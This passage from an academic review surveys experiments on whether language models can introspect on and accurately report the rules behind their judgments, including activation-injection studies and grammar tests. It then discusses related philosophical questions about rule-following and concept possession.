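In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) created such weights. They invented 100 decision-makers, each facing one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. He weighted each attribute by a random number from −100 to 100, so he was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in total. The training examples showed the options and the choice but not the weights.

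The researchers next had each model make 5,000 new choices and inferred the weights it was using. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

| Correlation between reported weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
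|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original models, without the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' reports were nearly useless, so common sense can't explain the 0.54 and 0.50. The models also couldn't have worked out the weights from their earlier choices, because those were in other conversations. For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. In earlier work, the highest correlation found for people's reports of their own weights was about 0.80.

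These correlations are impressive, but at 0.54 the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights, and even at 0.74 almost half is unexplained. A researcher who reconstructed a rule from such reports would get the main factors roughly right but many details wrong.

Training on accurate reports also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not taught the models. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. These untaught preferences are closer to the vignette case, where the weight a model gives each factor comes from its ordinary training. But the models' reports could match their choices without any self-knowledge. A model might choose the larger flat because people usually want more space, and guess from the same fact that space matters in its choices. The training may also have taught the models to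 use the scale better, for instance by giving negative numbers to attributes that made an option less attractive.

Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect, that is, whether they answer by somehow consulting their own workings. Learning to make Macbeth's choices may also have taught the models to describe his preferences. A reader who watched Macbeth choose fifty flats could also say what he likes, using knowledge about Macbeth and without introspecting.

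### Does a model predict itself better than another model could?

If a model has special information about itself, it should describe its own behaviour better than another model can. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) found some evidence of this. The researchers fine-tuned models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character, without writing the answers out. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models did, even though the others had been trained on the same facts about that behaviour.

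A model could do this by working out its answer internally and then reading off the second character, which would reveal what it will answer but not why. The models also failed to predict some features of longer answers, and they had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway their answers. That last result is discouraging for vignette studies, because asking a model whether a hint would change its answer is much like asking whether a broken rule would change its verdict.

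Comparing a model with others can also mislead, because two models may differ so much in general that each is bound to predict itself better. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore included models that differed from each other only in the random numbers from which their training started. They tested 21 open models on pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which was grammatical. For each pair, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the two sentences, and separately asked it questions such as which was the better English sentence.

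Both methods usually picked the grammatical sentence, but they often failed on different pairs. Their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two accurate methods agree on most pairs by chance alone, so they can score low on this scale and still usually give the same answer. If each were right 90% of the time, a score of 0.25 would mean that they gave the same answer to about 87% of pairs.

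The comparison with near-twins is stronger evidence. A model's answers to the questions matched its own sentence probabilities no better than expected from how similar the models were. Song and colleagues also found no sign of special access in a second experiment, in which the models judged which word was more likely to come next. They conclude that answering questions about language draws on different knowledge from producing it. Unlike Binder and colleagues, they did not train the models to predict their own behaviour, so the two results are compatible.

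The same control would work for thought experiments. A researcher could ask two similar models how much harm, blame and intention count towards their verdicts, turn each report into a rule, and test both rules on both models' verdicts about new cases. If a model's own report predicted its verdicts no better than the other model's report did, the reports would probably reflect general knowledge about such cases. They might still be useful for finding a rule that predicts the verdicts.

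### The dispute over introspection

Stronger evidence for introspection comes from experiments that change a model's internal state and then ask the model about it. Lindsey (2026) did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He found the activation pattern for a concept by recording a model's activations for a text about it and subtracting those for a comparison text. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected "thought".

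In one example, Lindsey injected the pattern for text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it noticed a thought which seemed to be about loudness or shouting. At the best settings, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. They reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, so they weren't inferring it from their own text.

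Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model to explain a verdict. He inserted an irrelevant word, "bread", into a reply by Opus 4.1 and then asked about it. The model normally described the word as an accident, but if he also injected the pattern for "bread" before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. This shows that a model's explanation can depend on its earlier internal state and still be wrong about what produced the answer, since the word was there only because Lindsey had inserted it.

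Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and says that models still fail most of the time. He requires a self-report to be accurate, to depend on the state it describes, and not to rest on the model's own earlier output. The model must also represent internally that it is in that state, though he acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence of this.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that the evidence doesn't yet establish introspection in this stronger sense. They point out that a program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size would detect many injections without representing anything about its own states. They also re-examined studies in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well as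 the models, so the models could have succeeded without information about their own activations.

Outside researchers could not repeat Lindsey's injections on the Claude models, so Singh and colleagues used open models. Like the Claude models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B detected a fair number of injections and raised few false alarms. The researchers then added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Both models often classified these as injections too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed close to chance and Qwen tended to answer that nothing had been done. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be responding to anything unusual.

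This weakens the case for introspection in the open models more than in Claude, because a general signal that something is wrong doesn't explain why Opus 4.1 could sometimes name the injected concept. However, the injected pattern may make related words more likely once the model has answered that something is there, so naming the concept isn't decisive evidence of introspection. Singh and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Lederman and Mahowald, which argues that models can detect that something is wrong but can't identify the injected concept.

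Neither side's experiments tested whether a model can report why it gave a verdict. A model that notices a disturbance researchers have made as strong as necessary may still not know how much a broken rule contributed to an ordinary answer. The dispute matters most where nobody can check a model's report, but with vignettes a researcher usually can, by changing the reported factor and collecting new verdicts.

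### Judging sentences without explaining them

People can often tell that a sentence is wrong without being able to say why, so grammar is a natural place to look for tacit concept use in models. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) extended the comparison between sentence probabilities and direct questions to 101 languages. The table gives the accuracy of the largest fine-tuned model in each of six families, averaged over all the languages. Guessing would score 50%.

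| Model | Higher probability for the correct sentence | Correct answer when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 79.2% | 57.3% |
| TinyAya (3.35B) | 74.6% | 54.8% |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 78.1% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 79.5% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 (35B) | 82.4% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 76.1% | 82.3% |

Llama 3's probabilities reflect much more grammar than its answers do. The difference almost disappears in Qwen 3.5 and reverses in Gemma 4, the newest of the Gemma models. The reversal comes partly from fine-tuning. Gemma 4 scored 85.6% by probability and 84.4% when asked before fine-tuning, which lowered the first score by more than nine points and the second by only two. For instance, the base model gave more probability to "many details remain to be worked out", while the fine-tuned model gave more to "many details remains".

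Chen and Jumelet's "inarticulate gap" is the difference between the scores for two ways of picking a sentence, neither of which requires the model to state a rule of grammar. A model could choose correctly every time and still give a wrong explanation of why verbs agree with their subjects.

In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) did ask models for the rule. They taught OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini small artificial languages by example. In one, most plurals in the examples ended in "-ka" ("mawg" became "mawgka"), but some nouns had their own endings. The models then formed the plurals of new nouns, and Ma and Xu asked them how they had decided.

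When five of the nine nouns in the examples were regular, GPT-4o added "-ka" to 41.7% of the new nouns but didn't correctly identify it as the regular ending in any of its 15 runs. O3-mini used the ending 75.6% of the time and identified it in 10 of 15 runs. Because "-ka" made up about 75% of the plurals in the examples, GPT-4o's 41.7% suggests that it hadn't learned much of a rule, rather than that it could apply a rule but not state it.

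A second language had two groups of content words, and each word had to follow one of its group's short marker words. GPT-4o rejected every ungrammatical sentence, including those that paired a marker with the wrong group, but it couldn't explain which markers belonged with which words. This is better evidence that a model can judge more than it can explain, but GPT-4o also rejected about 40% of the correct sentences, so it may have been rejecting whatever looked unfamiliar.

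O3-mini rejected nearly all the sentences, right or wrong. In many runs, its explanation was that it had compared each sentence with the examples and accepted only exact matches. This describes its verdicts well, even though the rule is a poor one for the language. But o3-mini was asked for the explanation at the end of the same conversation, so it could have inferred the rule from its earlier answers. To rule this out, Ma and Xu would have had to start a new conversation with the same examples and ask o3-mini how it would judge new sentences before it had judged any.

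## What does a gap between verdicts and stated rules show?

Suppose a model defines "intentional" as "aimed at" and then calls a side effect intentional although nobody aimed at it. The verdict may be wrong, the definition may be wrong, or it may be wrong to assume that one produces the other. There are at least six possible explanations, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation of the gap | What it predicts |
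|---|---|
| The model applies its stated rule but makes errors | Conflicts turn up in every kind of case, especially complicated ones, and become rarer when the model checks each condition in turn |
| It recites a textbook definition that plays no part in its verdicts | Teaching it to state a different definition leaves its verdicts unchanged |
| Its concept is regular but too complex for a short rule | A longer rule predicts its verdicts on new cases, and the short rule keeps failing in the same places |
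| One word covers several concepts | The conflicts disappear when the question specifies a single sense |
| Fine-tuning shaped its answers to sensitive cases | The conflicts occur only on sensitive topics, and not in a base model that handles control questions well |
| It has no stable concept | Irrelevant changes of wording reverse its verdicts, and no rule predicts new ones much better than guessing |

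A model misapplies its stated rule only if that rule normally produces its verdicts. If the model just recites the rule, something else must produce the verdicts, such as a more complex concept or habits from fine-tuning. Several of these explanations can therefore be true together, and a researcher has to test the role of the stated rule separately from the source of the verdicts.

A researcher could test whether a model uses its stated definition of "intentional" to judge cases by fine-tuning it on general texts that define the word as "aimed at or foreseen" but contain no verdicts on cases. If the model uses its definition, it should then start calling helpful side effects intentional too. If it only recites definitions, it should state the new one but keep its old verdicts.

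The study of rule-breaking by Nunes and colleagues offers a hint of recitation. In a follow-up, they read the reasoning that some models wrote before giving a verdict. The reasoning tended to discuss the rule's text even when a character had gone against the rule's purpose but not its text. It seldom mentioned purpose, although purpose clearly affected the models' verdicts. But the sample was small, and reasoning about the text alone could fairly explain a verdict that nobody broke the rule. Showing a mismatch would require comparing each piece of reasoning with the verdict that followed it.

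Nunes and colleagues also cite work in which models' judgments of concrete cases were sometimes uncorrelated with their answers to abstract questions. They note that memorisation could explain this if the abstract and concrete material in the training text favoured different answers, but they think models generalise too much for this to be the explanation. However, a model might generalise separately from the two kinds of text. When asked to define knowledge, it could draw on what people write about the definition, and when judging a case, it could draw on what people write about who knew what.

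### A gap confined to harmful outcomes

The invented model from the earlier comparison defined "intentional" as "aimed at", but called 38 of 40 harmful side effects intentional and only 2 of 40 helpful ones. Careless errors would affect both groups about equally, but the model might be wrongly treating the harm as something the agent aimed at. The researcher can test this by asking in a fresh conversation whether harming the environment was one of the chairman's aims. If the model answers "yes" in most of the 38 stories, it is misreading motives and may be applying its definition as stated. If it answers "no", it identifies the aims correctly, but its verdicts still conflict with its definition.

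An answer in one conversation may not reflect what happened inside the model in another. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a more direct check, using subject-verb agreement as an example. Researchers train a simple classifier to read from a model's activations whether the subject is singular or plural. They then alter that information and see whether the verb changes, which shows whether the model uses it. When the model writes the wrong verb form, they can also check whether its activations encoded a singular subject as plural, or the reverse, and whether correcting the activations corrects the verb.

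For the side-effect stories, the classifier would distinguish results that an agent aimed at from results he only foresaw. If the activations represented the harm as an aim, and correcting this changed the verdict to "no", the model's mistake would be about the agent's motives. If removing the distinction from the activations changed no verdicts, the model would appear to state the definition without using it to reach them.

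The researcher can test whether "intentionally" covers several concepts by replacing it with more specific words. If the model answers "knowingly" in all 80 stories and "on purpose" in none, neither answer depends on harm. "Intentionally" then apparently has a broad sense that the model uses for harm and a narrow one that it uses for help, though the researcher would still have to explain why harm changes the sense. If the model instead answers "on purpose" in 35 harmful stories and 3 helpful ones, the gap remains after the senses are separated, and harm seems to affect even the narrow sense.

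If the model has one complex concept, the rule "aimed at, or foreseen and harmful" may describe it. But a rule about breaking norms might fit the 80 stories equally well, so the researcher needs new stories for which the two rules give different results. One could be about an official who foresees that his plan will break a cruel law, to everyone's benefit. Another could be about a company that foreseeably harms a competitor by selling a better product, which breaks no norm.

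It is harder to tell whether fine-tuning created the pattern. Raimondi and colleagues found a clear side-effect effect only in fine-tuned models, but their base models may have been bad at answering the questions. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) reports a similar contrast for decision-making biases, which were minimal or absent in base models and pronounced in most categories after fine-tuning. Because those biases were not about harm or blame, this result suggests that fine-tuning changes more than a model's answers to sensitive questions.

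A cleaner test would be to fine-tune a base model only on neutral subjects, such as recipes and arithmetic. If the model then gave the same 38 to 2 split, the split must have come from ordinary text, and fine-tuning would only have made it visible. If the split appeared only after training on people's preferences among answers about harm, those preferences would be the likelier source. Raimondi and colleagues do not determine how much training on sample answers and on human preferences each contribute.

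A split this regular means the model probably has a stable concept, unless it is reacting to the words "harm" and "help" themselves. Rewriting the outcomes as plain facts, such as fewer or more fish in a river, would show whether the wording causes the split.

### Can a rule settle how to apply it?

All these tests assume that everyone can tell what the model's definition implies. Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule call this assumption into question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the best-known version, which comes from Saul Kripke. Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" he has always meant another function, "quus":

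$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If that suggestion is correct, the right answer is 5. The sceptic admits that the person adding got every earlier sum right, but those sums fit both functions. The person might reply that he learned a general rule, such as counting out two heaps, pushing them together and counting the result. The sceptic can then ask what he meant by "counting", since every earlier use of that word also fits some odd alternative meaning.

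The same move can make a gap disappear. If the model uses "aimed at" to mean what most people mean by "aimed at, or foreseen and harmful", then 76 of its 80 verdicts agree with its definition. The researcher could ask for a clearer definition, and the model might add that people aim at a result when they act in order to bring it about. But the model might also use "in order to" differently from most people.

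Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) describes a different regress. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing, but does not accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept a further premise, that if the first two statements are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this premise but still not the conclusion, so Achilles needs another premise, and so on without end.

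Kripke's sceptic doubts what a rule means, whereas Carroll's Tortoise understands its premises but doesn't act on them. As in Ryle's regress of instructions, adding another premise can't help, because the Tortoise would still have to draw the conclusion. Similarly, a prompt can define "intentionally" as "aimed at", state that the chairman did not aim at the harm, and instruct the model to follow the definition, but the model still has to apply it and answer "no".

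If these arguments are right, nobody can write out a concept so fully that the text alone settles every case. People can't do it for "knowledge" or "lie", so a model's failure to do it is no evidence that it lacks the concept. But not every contradiction can be excused this way. English speakers agree well enough about "aimed at" to say what it implies about the chairman. Kripke's own solution relies on this kind of agreement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that we can judge that someone means green by "green" if her use of the word agrees with ours. It is therefore fair to ask a model for a rule that lets other people predict its verdicts on new cases. The definition "aimed at" doesn't let them do that, whatever the model might privately mean by it.

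### Errors, or correct uses of another concept?

Some philosophers answer Kripke's sceptic by appealing to dispositions. On the simplest version, a person means addition by "plus" if she would give the sum whenever asked. Language models seem well suited to this reply, because researchers can put almost any case to them as often as they like. But people are also disposed to make mistakes, and how someone would answer doesn't settle how she ought to answer. If a model is disposed to call foreseen harm intentional, we can't tell from that disposition alone whether it is misapplying a narrow concept or correctly applying a broad one.

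Millière and Buckner discuss the same difficulty using a frog whose brain enters a certain state when a fly passes, and occasionally when a bee does. We could say that the state represents flies and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents flies or bees and is never wrong. A common solution is to ask what the state is for. If natural selection preserved it because it helped frogs catch flies, then it represents flies and is wrong when a bee triggers it.

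Training might play the role of natural selection for a language model. If people rewarded the model for distinguishing what agents aim at from what they merely foresee, its verdicts that foreseen harm is intentional are probably errors. If they rewarded it for calling foreseen harm intentional, as most people do, the same verdicts are correct and the model's definition needs changing. Two models could therefore give the same verdicts and definitions, but only one would be giving mistaken verdicts. Developers rarely publish enough about their training data for outsiders to check which answers were rewarded.

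The sceptic's argument also affects what a high score can show. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* that no finite set of correct answers establishes that a model has learned the rule for further cases. They report that models trained on addition were nearly perfect on numbers of familiar length, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. That is good evidence that those models had not learned to add, and it doesn't depend on Kripke's argument. His sceptic would raise the same doubt even about a model or person that never made a mistake.

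Barman and colleagues recommend testing separately whether a model can form a general rule and whether it can apply that rule. In one of their tests, a model turns a school arithmetic problem into a formula, then uses the formula on a variant with new numbers. Like comparing definitions with verdicts, this helps locate a failure. It still produces only finitely many answers, so it can't satisfy the sceptic either.

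### Is regular sorting enough for having a concept?

Nunes and colleagues give the best argument for crediting models with concepts. They count a model as competent if its verdicts change with relevant differences between cases but not with irrelevant ones. Agreement with people is neither necessary nor sufficient for competence in this sense. The models they tested met much of this standard when judging whether a rule was broken, including in new stories.

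The standard depends on knowing which differences are relevant. The text and purpose of a rule are uncontroversial candidates, but philosophers disagree about whether harm is relevant to intention at all. If moral evaluation is part of the concept of intention, a model that calls side effects intentional only when they are harmful is using the concept competently. If it isn't, the model is making a systematic error. Using this standard to grade a model's concept of intention therefore requires taking a side in that dispute.

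*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) supports the generous view with evidence from thousands of object concepts. It concludes that learning to predict text can by itself produce representations like people's. The philosophical argument, which Millière and Buckner attribute to Piantadosi and Hill, is that a concept gets its meaning from how it relates to other concepts. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" have clear meanings although we can't point to an example of either. Text contains much evidence about these relations, so a model could learn them without seeing or touching anything.

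Critics reply that having a concept takes more than sorting things and relating words. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that a concept is more than a way of classifying, and that models lack competence with the concept of a sentence being true in English. On its account, anyone competent with that concept would know how to make assertions that achieve what speakers normally aim at. If a model doesn't understand what it means for a sentence to be true, it is hard to see how it could know what the sentence means. A defender can answer that a model's false assertions are weak evidence of missing competence, because people who understand truth also make careless assertions.

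Other critics hold that models only imitate human text. A crude version of the argument is that models do nothing but predict words, because developers train them to predict the next word. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The training objective doesn't fully describe what a trained system does, and fine-tuning adds further objectives.

A better argument is that models do more than copy but succeed only on cases close to their training examples. If so, their verdicts should become much less reliable as stories become less familiar. The new vignettes about rule-breaking hardly test this, because they stayed close to published ones. A better test would use stories with quite different structures, such as one in which five people each foresee part of a harm but none foresees all of it.

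*Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) offers an argument that doesn't depend on any test. It imagines two communities that live in utterly different worlds and share no concepts. By coincidence, they use the same words, and each word follows the others with the same probabilities. A model trained on this text could not determine which community's concepts the words express. But it is doubtful that two such languages could have matching statistics throughout. Even if they did, a word's history might settle which concept it expresses. According to Millière and Buckner, Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words can refer to things through the chain of human uses that led to its training text. Similarly, a speaker can refer to a historical figure she knows almost nothing about. The chain of uses may give the model's sentences meaning without showing that the model grasps the concepts.

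Wittgenstein's remarks lead to a further objection. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a machine can match the pattern of addition without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means taking part in a practice in which others can evaluate one's performance, correct it and ask for a justification. On this view, even a model whose verdicts matched its definition perfectly would only be conforming to a pattern, so the size of the gap doesn't show whether a model follows a rule.

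One could reply that people do correct models, both in fine-tuning and in conversation. Barman and colleagues answer that people in an ongoing practice hold a speaker to a rule, whereas a model's test answers are only compared with a fixed record of past judgments. That is true of a test, but not of a chat in which a user objects and the model defends or withdraws its answer. The disagreement is then about whether such exchanges count as taking part in the practice, and more verdicts on vignettes are unlikely to resolve it.

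### Artificial intuitions

A model's verdicts might be useful to philosophers even if they neither match nor predict people's. *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* defends this "non-predictive" use of models in experimental philosophy. People often misunderstand thought experiments, and irrelevant factors influence their answers. If a model could avoid both problems, its verdicts might be better evidence than ours about questions such as whether free will is compatible with determinism. Disagreeing with people would then not count against the model.

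The paper tests this idea on free will. Models understood the deterministic scenarios better than human participants did, but framing and question order still strongly affected the models' verdicts. The paper concludes that models are not yet reliable enough and would need substantial technical improvement.

Even if a model's verdicts were perfectly steady, a philosopher would need some reason to think that they track free will and not just some regularity in its training, since a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is steady too. If the debate is about the freedom that people care about when they hold each other responsible, people's verdicts seem hard to replace. In *Philosophical Intuitions in the Free Will Debate*, Inarimori compares the intuitions of ordinary people, philosophers and AI systems, and concludes that ordinary people's should count most.

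Andow (2020), in *Intuitions about cases as evidence (for how we should think)*, proposes that philosophers who appeal to cases are often trying to improve a concept, and that intuitions are evidence about the standards an improved concept should meet. A model's verdicts could help with this, even without any special authority, by drawing attention to a case or distinction that people had overlooked. For instance, if a model's definition of knowledge conflicted with its verdict on Smith's ten coins, philosophers would have a reason to re-examine the definition. They would still have to judge Smith's case for themselves, as Gettier's readers did.
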